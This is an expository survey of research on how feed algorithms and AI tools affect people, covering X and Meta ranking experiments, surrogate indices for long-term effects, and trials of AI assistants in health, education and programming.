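Researchers who can't change a platform's ranking can instead pay people to change their settings. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with active American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

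Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

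Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. Among the 3,759 people who had been using it, the same index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. This group was three times as large as the other, so a small sample can't explain the missing effect. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on party loyalty and hostility between the parties, or on well-being.

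Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm were following at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led her to, so their posts appear in her chronological feed too. The chronological feeds of people who had switched contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't.

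Another possible explanation is that the two groups of users differed to begin with. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users of the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were also older and better educated on average. Reweighting the data to remove such measured differences did not eliminate the result, but it can't remove unmeasured ones, such as a stronger wish for control.

A browser extension allows more precise changes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer before the 2024 election. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four.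 After three days without changes, for a week the extension either moved flagged posts far down people's feeds or added more of them. The control groups' feeds kept their usual order.

People who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only narrowly exclude zero. Short surveys inside the feed showed that flagged posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterwards, or in reposts, likes or time spent on X. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

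Earlier experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election had found no such political effects. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different posts, but their attitudes didn't change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another of these experiments, which reduced how many posts people saw from politically like-minded sources.

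| Experiment | Change | Length | Hostility to the other party | Other political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | No significant change | More conservative on current issues |
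| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 7 days | Lower | Not reported |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | More hostile posts | 7 days | Higher | Not reported |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers found no significant political effect from switching the algorithm off, either on Meta's platforms or on X. The effects on X appeared only when the algorithm was switched on for people who hadn't been using it, which the Meta researchers didn't test.

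The re-ranking experiment also made a narrower change, cutting people's exposure to the flagged posts by 91%, whereas a chronological feed changes everything at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may partly have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings within a day or so of people last seeing a changed feed, so the effect they found might also have faded over three months.

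Meta's algorithm changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes, so those changes may account for much of the gap. The 24% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison during an unusual election, so it can't isolate the effect of the changes either. But it does show that the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta didn't normally use. Experiments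 run without a platform's cooperation have the same problem, because X could also have changed its algorithm during the experiments there without telling anyone.

Interference limits all of these experiments. Milli and colleagues note that changing individual users' feeds can't show how an algorithm affects what people post. If ranking by engagement makes politicians angrier, both groups in an experiment see the angrier politicians. To measure this effect, a platform would have to use different algorithms in whole communities or countries, and it would soon run out of separate ones to compare.

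### When another trial isn't possible

Developers update their models far more often than anyone can repeat a trial. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of its program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. Version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%, but did not improve on interval cancers. Hospitals that install the newer version can't learn its effect on women directly from the trial.

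One approach, called off-policy evaluation, uses records of an old policy (a rule for choosing actions) to estimate how a new one would have done. It works if the old policy chose partly at random and someone recorded the chances. The estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ *Y*ᵢ × (new policy's chance of choosing the action person *i* got) / (old policy's chance of choosing it).

Imagine a school that offered each of 1,000 struggling pupils either tutoring, with a chance of 20%, or a call to the parents, with a chance of 80%. Half of the pupils had low marks and half had poor attendance. The school now wants to tutor everyone with low marks and call the parents of everyone with poor attendance. By luck, 100 pupils with low marks have already had tutoring, and 70 of them graduated. Another 400 with poor attendance have already had the call, and 240 graduated. Each tutored pupil counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each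 of the others 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, so the estimate is

(70 × 5 + 240 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 65%.

Simply pooling the 500 pupils would give 62%, because too few of them had low marks.

The method can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took, and it becomes unreliable for actions the policy rarely took. If the chance of tutoring had been 1%, about five pupils would have had to represent 500. Platforms can plan for this by showing a few items at random, as Twitter did with some of its recommended tweets. A hospital has less freedom to choose treatments at random, and many systems always take the same action for the same input.

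Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose a method that doesn't need random choices for each patient. It uses an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst results that an untested model could have had. Consider an invented trial in which 1,000 patients had chest X-rays and radiologists used an old model to help diagnose them. A new model makes the same diagnosis for 900 patients, 855 of whom survived, and has been equally accurate for patients like them. For the other 100, 80 of whom survived, the old model was wrong and the new one is right.

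| Assumption | Survivors among the 900 | Survivors among the 100 | Overall survival with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate models that give the same diagnosis lead to the same outcome | 855 | 0 to 100 | 85.5% to 95.5% |
| In addition, a correct diagnosis never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one | 855 | 80 to 100 | 93.5% to 95.5% |

Since 93.5% of patients survived with the old model, the new one would do no harm and could raise survival by at most 2 percentage points.

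When the two models differ in accuracy, Zhang and colleagues assume that doctors trust the more accurate one more, and that this extra trust helps patients when the model's diagnosis is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Researchers can partly test these assumptions if the trial included several models. If patients did better with a model that misdiagnosed them than with one that diagnosed them correctly, the assumption about correct diagnoses must be false. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption true.

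Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a simulation with partly artificial data. It is most useful when researchers eventually learn the correct answer for every patient, and it requires that the prediction doesn't change that answer. The method therefore suits diagnosis better than dropout scores, since a school that acts on a score hopes to change whether the pupil leaves. Even a correct diagnosis can do harm, as when a radiologist identifies a harmless cancer and the patient gets treatment she would have been better off without.

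### Watching a system after launch

Once a system is running, most organisations rely on monitoring. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who work on learning systems in banking, online shopping and technology companies. In six groups, teams tracked their system's predictions, such as the share of cases it flagged. If that share jumps from 5% to 20%, either the population has changed or something has broken. Such checks can catch faults sooner. One team took a few months to discover that a faulty filter had been removing a quarter of its data.

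A system can run as designed without helping anyone. For example, a hospital's system could keep sending alerts for 15% of patients while nurses stop responding to them. Teams in four groups also tracked outcomes, mostly business measures such as sales or prevented losses. They struggled to trace changes in these measures to changes in the model, because the effects were small and other things also kept changing. Results can also arrive too late to be useful. One team wanted customers' opinions but had nowhere in its product to ask for them.

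The selective labels problem often makes a system's effect hard to measure. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment never learns whether it was legitimate. Teams in two of the groups used holdouts to address this. One team generated predictions for a portion of its traffic but didn't act on them.

Others said that regulations or the risk of losses prevented them from withholding the system. Some teams gave experiments a low priority because they were expensive and the effects were small. Leest and colleagues didn't speak to hospitals or schools, where objections to withholding help are likely to be stronger.

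These objections are convincing when there is good evidence that a system works, but weaker when nobody knows whether it does, because people in the holdout may be no worse off than everyone else. Sometimes a fair comparison requires no extra withholding. A hospital group that can install alerts in only two hospitals a month has to make the others wait anyway, so it can choose the order at random.

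## How can long-term effects be judged from short trials?

Even a well-run randomised trial usually ends before the outcomes that matter have happened. A school that tries smaller classes gets test scores within a year, but must wait decades to see what the pupils earn. Online companies face a shorter delay. They care about results over a quarter or a year, while a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper grew out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities.

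Companies keep experiments short partly because they run so many. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and these have to share the same users.

Waiting until the end of an experiment doesn't always help, because the effects are often tiny. Netflix can then measure retention, the share of members who have kept their subscriptions. But Chou (2026) explains in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that the vast majority of changes to a digital product affect retention too little to detect without a very large experiment. If 90% of members normally stay, detecting a rise to 90.1% with 80% power would take about 1.4 million people in each group.

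### Predicting the outcome from early signs

A surrogate is a short-term measure that researchers use to predict an effect on a long-term outcome, as cancer trials use tumour size in place of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a good one. Let *W* be 1 for people who got the treatment and 0 for the rest, *S* their short-term results, *X* what researchers knew about them beforehand, and *Y* the long-term outcome. Prentice's condition is

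P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W* = 1) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W* = 0).

Once researchers know a person's background and short-term results, knowing whether she got the treatment doesn't help them predict her long-term outcome.

A single short-term measure seldom meets this condition, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method uses data from the new trial, which show who got the treatment and their short-term measures, and an older dataset with the same short-term measures and the long-term outcome. The older dataset need not show who was treated.

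Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes will help pupils to graduate, and has only maths and reading scores so far. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the older records, fit a formula that predicts graduation from the two scores. Say that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6-point higher chance.
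2. Use the formula to predict each pupil's chance of graduating in the new trial. This prediction is the surrogate index, E[*Y* | *S*, *X*].
3. Subtract the average prediction for pupils in ordinary classes from the average for pupils in smaller ones.

If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. The weights, 0.4 and 0.6, come from the older records, so the district doesn't have to decide which subject matters more.

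The estimate is right only under several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the district |
|---|---|
| The groups in the trial are comparable | Determined parents get their children into the smaller classes |
| The short-term measures carry the whole effect | Smaller classes also build confidence, which the tests miss |
| Nothing unrecorded affects both the short-term measures and the outcome | A settled home improves both scores and the chance of graduating |
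| The relation between them is the same in both sets of data | The older records come from before a change in the exams |

Random assignment deals with only the first. Prentice's condition covers the second and third. It can't be tested with the two data sets, because neither records both who got the treatment and what eventually happened to them.

Researchers can test the method on a trial that already has long-term results. Athey and colleagues used nine years of results from a job-training programme tested in four places in California. They set aside the long-term results from one place, Riverside, and the record of who got training in the other three. An index based on six quarters of data on employment, earnings and public aid came close to the real long-term effect in Riverside. For employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, which would need about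 2.4 times as many people to be as precise. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the later results that is unrelated to the early ones.

This was a fairly favourable test, since all four places ran the same programme in the same state. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a future job-training trial could use one of them.

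A surrogate index can be a better guide to long-term effects than early results alone. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from such an index were, after the first month, indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach.

### When the prediction has the wrong sign

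Suppose a news feed's past records show that users who click on one more post a day have retention 2 percentage points higher. The team starts to favour clickbait, and in a two-week experiment users click on one more post a day. But the headlines also disappoint people, who gradually lose trust in the feed, and this lowers retention by 3 percentage points.

predicted effect = 1 × 2 = +2 points

true effect = 1 × 2 − 3 = −1 point

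This is the surrogate paradox, in which a surrogate gives the wrong sign for the long-term effect. The prediction failed because only part of the effect came through clicks, even though the experiment was sound and each click may have been worth 2 points. Adding a measure of trust to the index would help, if the company had one that changed within two weeks.

The paradox can arise even when a treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of free time, which makes people watch more and makes them more likely to keep a subscription. Past records will therefore exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention.

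The estimated long-term effect can have the wrong sign if a change also affects different people differently. Suppose that 80 of every 100 subscribers will stay whatever happens, and 20 are wavering. A new design adds an hour of weekly viewing for each loyal subscriber and takes half an hour from each waverer, so average viewing rises by 0.7 hours. But viewing affects only the waverers' decision to stay, and each hour lost lowers their retention by 10 percentage points. Their retention therefore falls by 5 points, and the company's overall retention falls by 1 point.

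A surrogate can also stop working because people exploit it. One participant in the 2026 workshop described a company whose past experiments show that changes that raise engagement on day 7 also raise it on day 60. A team could then send users a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would jump, but the team could no longer use the past experiments to predict engagement on day 60. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it becomes more tempting to exploit a surrogate as its record improves.

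### How often this happens online

Most of the workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They suspected that published work exaggerates how often they do, because reversals are more interesting to read about. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2012 paper in which Microsoft researchers couldn't find any experiment where a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

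Effects more often change in size over time than in direction. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5% over time. On the internet radio service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The participants also found that a very simple surrogate is often hard to beat, namely the long-run metric itself measured over a shorter period. For example, two weeks of viewing can serve as a guide to two months of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how well this works at Netflix. For 1,098 new versions of its personalisation algorithms, they compared the effect measured over 63 days with a prediction from the first 14.

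The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, mostly for changes that had no significant effect by either method. The launch decisions are more informative. For every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, the 14-day prediction would have selected 65, along with about 17 others that had no significant benefit at 63 days. It would not have selected any that were significantly harmful. The researchers calculate that running about 50% more experiments would make up for the missed successes, and testing for two weeks instead of two months could make room for far more than that.

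The comparison was an easy test, though, because the long-term outcome was a daily average over all 63 days, and 22% of those were the same 14 days used to predict it. Two months is also short compared with the time some effects take to appear.

Most of the known reversals involve the quality or relevance of what people see. Facebook kept one group of users on a ranking with fewer quality controls, and the largest effects came from switching off the controls on clickbait and on pages full of adverts. The table lists that experiment with three others that Sigerson and colleagues describe.

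| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality controls | After a month, users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, it was higher than in the holdout |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, it had risen |
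| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually came back less often |

Participants named two other exceptions. Games that push players hard to spend money can gain revenue at first and lose it when the players leave. Pricing tests can mislead on a site like Airbnb, where some people book much further ahead than others.

So reversals may be rare among all experiments and still common among those that matter most to users. A team that judged YouTube's change at three weeks would have dropped it. Short deadlines can also affect which ideas people try. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, cite evidence that cancer researchers have favoured treatments they can evaluate with short-run outcomes.

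The evidence that reversals are rare is also thin. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has published systematic data on how effects develop. Companies tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, especially when a change looks obviously bad. They therefore seldom run a change that starts badly for long enough to see whether it recovers, as YouTube's did, so this kind of reversal is probably undercounted.

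### Learning from past experiments

Most surrogate indices are built from records of what people happened to do, which are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a change. In a 21-month experiment on adverts at Pandora, researchers compared the true effects with estimates from a range of such methods. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop's participants generally preferred to build indices from past experiments, in which changes were assigned to people at random.

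Bibaut and colleagues show how comparing many past experiments can remove the distortion caused by differences in people's free time. If an experiment raised viewing, it did so for reasons unrelated to how much free time people had. The comparison therefore shows how much retention tends to change when a company changes viewing, which can't be learned from records of ordinary behaviour.

Chance differences between groups complicate the comparison. Suppose a company runs many sham experiments in which both groups get the same product. In some of them, one group will happen to contain more people with free time, and both its viewing and its retention will be higher. Across the experiments, differences in viewing will therefore correlate with differences in retention, even though the experiments changed nothing. The company can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random into two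 halves, then measuring the effect on viewing in one half and the effect on retention in the other. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so only real effects will produce a correlation.

Even this method assumes that the effect of viewing on retention doesn't depend on hidden traits. The effect did depend on them in the example of the loyal and wavering subscribers, so past experiments might have misled the company there too. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also extends the surrogate index to cases with unrecorded common causes.

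Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, predict a new experiment's long-term effects directly from the effects measured in past experiments. Their method uses the first 20 days of the new experiment to find past ones whose effects developed similarly, then uses the effects of those experiments at day 55 to make the prediction. They tested it on records of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash.

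This could help when a change has an effect only because it is new. A person who orders a lot of food in the first three weeks will probably still be ordering a lot in the eighth, so an ordinary index fitted to customers' records will predict that extra orders from a redesigned app will last as well. Past experiments may show that such extra orders usually fade. At DoorDash, effects followed a different pattern over time from customers' orders and other outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00002). This is evidence against the assumptions of the ordinary index, at least in its linear form.

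The researchers had only group averages, so they compared their method with simplified versions of the surrogate index, not the full one. The method also needs a large number of long experiments, and many companies have too few. An index built for notifications may not work for ranking.

When a company can measure both the surrogate and its real goal, it has to decide how much to trust each. Companies often settle such questions with an overall evaluation criterion, a single number that determines whether a change counts as a success. Chou proposes

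criterion = *a* × effect on the proxy + (1 − *a*) × effect on the north star,

where the "north star" is the company's main measure of success, such as retention, and *a* is between 0 and 1. The best value of *a* depends on how closely the two effects have gone together in past experiments and on how many people are in the new one. With the settings of Chou's basic simulation, the formula gives *a* = 0.93 for 1,000 people per group, 0.21 for 10,000 and 0.02 for 100,000. The proxy's effects are typically ten times as large as the north star's in this simulation, so at 10,000 people the proxy still has more influence on the decision. At 100,000 the north star has more.

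Chou concludes that a company with an excellent proxy should run many small experiments, and one with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger ones. This approach makes good use of the proxy, but a company that runs only small experiments may be slow to notice when the proxy stops predicting long-term effects.

Participants in the workshop were wary of complicated indices for the more practical reason that managers want to know why a number moved and lose trust in one that nobody can explain. Managers may also trust a precise surrogate estimate too much, because its narrow margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that the assumptions behind it are false.

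All of these methods still have problems. A permanent change to a feed goes on affecting people after the experiment ends, so two weeks of data can't show its whole effect. Short experiments also include too many heavy users and leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. They are therefore less likely to count people who have begun to avoid a feed because it upsets them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Even a few long-term experiments would let a company check its surrogates.

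### Does retention track well-being?

In the California study, the long-term outcome was whether people had jobs, which matters to them. In the online studies, it is mostly activity, retention or revenue. Cunningham and colleagues list daily users and revenue among the typical top-level goals of a platform. A perfect surrogate for either would solve the company's problem, but would not by itself show whether users are better off.

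Long-run retention may be a better guide than short-run clicks. Over two years, Facebook's users became less active without the controls on clickbait, which suggests that people eventually turn away from material that disappoints them. They may be slower to give up something that makes them lose sleep.

Retention is a good surrogate for well-being only if it meets the same conditions as any other surrogate. The 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook gives reason to doubt that it does, since leaving improved their well-being but reduced their later use. Using retention to predict the effect on their well-being would have given the wrong sign. However, leaving a platform is a much bigger change than a new ranking, so the result may not apply to ranking changes.

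Direct evidence on the effects of ranking is scarce, and most of it shows little effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook's survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being from its "meaningful social interactions" ranking. If half of them were in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations. The same ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of unfavourable comparison with others by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

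These results fit more than one explanation. Ranking may matter little to most people's lives, or a lot to a few. It may also affect people by changing what others post, which these experiments don't measure. Because the effects on well-being are so close to zero, researchers can't tell whether changes that raise retention also tend to raise well-being.

One platform at the earlier workshop advised companies to aim for something narrower. A company can, for instance, reduce how often strangers send teenagers unwanted messages and see the reduction in a survey. Another platform suggested asking people about their last visit as a whole, as a step between asking about single posts and asking about their lives. These answers would be another surrogate, so a company would have to check them against well-being in a long experiment. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about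 6,300 survey answers from each group, far fewer people than Netflix would need to detect a change of a tenth of a point in retention.

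## What do trials of AI assistants show that benchmarks do not?

Developers can't run a trial of every new version of an AI assistant, so they rely heavily on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It measures what the model can do alone, when somebody has already written the question out in full. A trial compares how well people do with the assistant to how well other people do without it.

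Suppose 100 people with symptoms have to decide how urgently they need a doctor, and 40 would choose correctly on their own. They consult an assistant that is right on 90% of the written cases in a benchmark, but only 70 of them mention the symptom that matters. The assistant gives 63 of those 70 the right advice, and 44 follow it. If the other 56 people choose as well as they would have alone, 22 of them get it right, for a total of 66. The assistant therefore adds 26 correct choices, or fewer if its bad advice misleads anyone, whereas one might expect 50 from its benchmark score.

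A model that was never wrong would raise the total only to 69, while the imperfect model would raise it to 78 if everyone mentioned the important symptom. The benchmark can't measure this because its questions already include the symptom and nobody has to act on the answers.

Human trials take far more work than benchmarks. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers gave an assistant to about half of 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients, and compared 9,347 consultations between the two groups from the spring and summer of 2025. The assistant itself cost about 4 cents per patient.

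### Health: what people ask and what they take from the answer

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care and what kind.

*CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on written descriptions of patients. The assistant recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have dealt with at home.

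Such figures depend partly on how researchers ask the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the models 17 scenarios, both in the original study's exam-like format and as messages like those a patient might write. Across the five models, the results in the two formats differed by 6.4 percentage points. Real patients are likely to add further differences. Someone who is short of breath may not think to mention that she has asthma, whereas a researcher imitating her message knows which facts matter.

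An answer can also fail to help even when it contains the right advice. *CARE-Bench* describes replies to vague questions that combine home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. An examiner could find the correct recommendation in such a reply, but a worried reader could also find support for staying in bed. *CARE-Bench* suggests that it may be better to ask for the missing facts and add a brief precaution. This approach is sensible, but tests without patients can't measure how many people would answer the questions or go to hospital when they should.

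### Learning: what students stop doing themselves

A student's score while using an assistant measures what the two can do together. Researchers have to test her without the assistant to find out what she has learned.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran a supervised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in a limited time. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ordinary AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. The students who had used AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage on the second. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, and they said they found learning more enjoyable.

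The gains lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This suggests the benefit depends on which part of the work a student hands over. But the students chose how to use the tool, and the ones who let it write may have been less interested in the topic to begin with. Researchers could test this by assigning some students a tool that only tutors and others a tool that also writes.

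Evidence from ordinary schoolwork is less encouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths programme, including 3.2 million learning interactions. It compares word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require drawing on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high-school students and 9.0% among middle-school students, with no detectable change in grade 5.

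Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students built less knowledge as well as spending less time, which suggests they had not simply become more efficient. The study isn't a randomised trial, and both researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS. Comparing two kinds of problem does rule out explanations that would affect both equally, such as a general loss of interest in maths after the pandemic.

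Both studies may be right. In the supervised experiment, the students had a set period to spend on the topic, so they could use any time they saved on writing to read. Students at home can spend that time on something else.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an assistant designed for teaching, which checks students' mathematical proofs and answers their questions. Among 148 students, those with access did significantly better on homework than a control group, but an assistant can improve homework without teaching anything. Frequent users of the proof checker also did better in the final exam, but this is a correlation, and students chose how much to use the tool. Some of the 19 students interviewed worried about relying on it too much.

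*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory randomised trial of LearnLM, a model adjusted for teaching, in five British secondary schools. Human tutors supervised the sessions. The early results were good, but the researchers measured learning within the sessions, and students didn't receive the same kind of support throughout. The researchers want later trials to keep each student on one kind of support for months and to use external exams.

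### Work: speed, and what happens after the code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether programmers know if an AI assistant helps them. Programmers might be expected to know, because they have good reason to care how quickly they work and can judge whether code runs.

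Researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had about 1.1 million lines of code each and strict standards. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as faults to fix, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Because the programmers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by dividing the same work into smaller pieces.

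| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the programmers' belief that they had saved a fifth of their time lies well outside it. They were reasonable judges of time in general, as their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, perhaps because nobody does the same task both with and without it.

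Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but some of their time went to writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to the code it produced. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help and the AI lacked much of their knowledge of the project.

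Programmers wrote 47% more code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI, so a company that measured productivity by lines of code might have reached the opposite conclusion. Benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. In preliminary tests, AI agents working alone often got the main function of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count many of these attempts as successes.

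Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to beginners or new projects, where an assistant may help more. They also expected better models to help even experienced programmers.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger experiment on how AI affects the time programmers take, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, AI was now estimated to reduce the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because programmers had become unwilling to give up AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept certain tasks out of the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an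 hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

A trial can miss the benefit of AI if participants leave out the tasks it helps with most. A programmer might have ten tasks, eight of which take her 5 hours each with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each without it and 2 hours each with it, so AI reduces her total from 80 hours to 44, or by 45%. If she leaves out the two long tasks because she is unwilling to do them without AI, the trial will show no effect.

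METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Asking people how much AI helps them is not a substitute for measuring it. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial.

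Even when programmers write code faster, their users may not get much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: those that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

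| What the researchers counted | Amount with AI, as a multiple of the amount without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

A commit count would suggest a gain of 180%, and a count of releases a gain of 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with a single stage and equal weights,

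output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3).

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would reach only 1.26. Further improvement in writing code can therefore add very little unless AI also takes over some of the later work or speeds it up.

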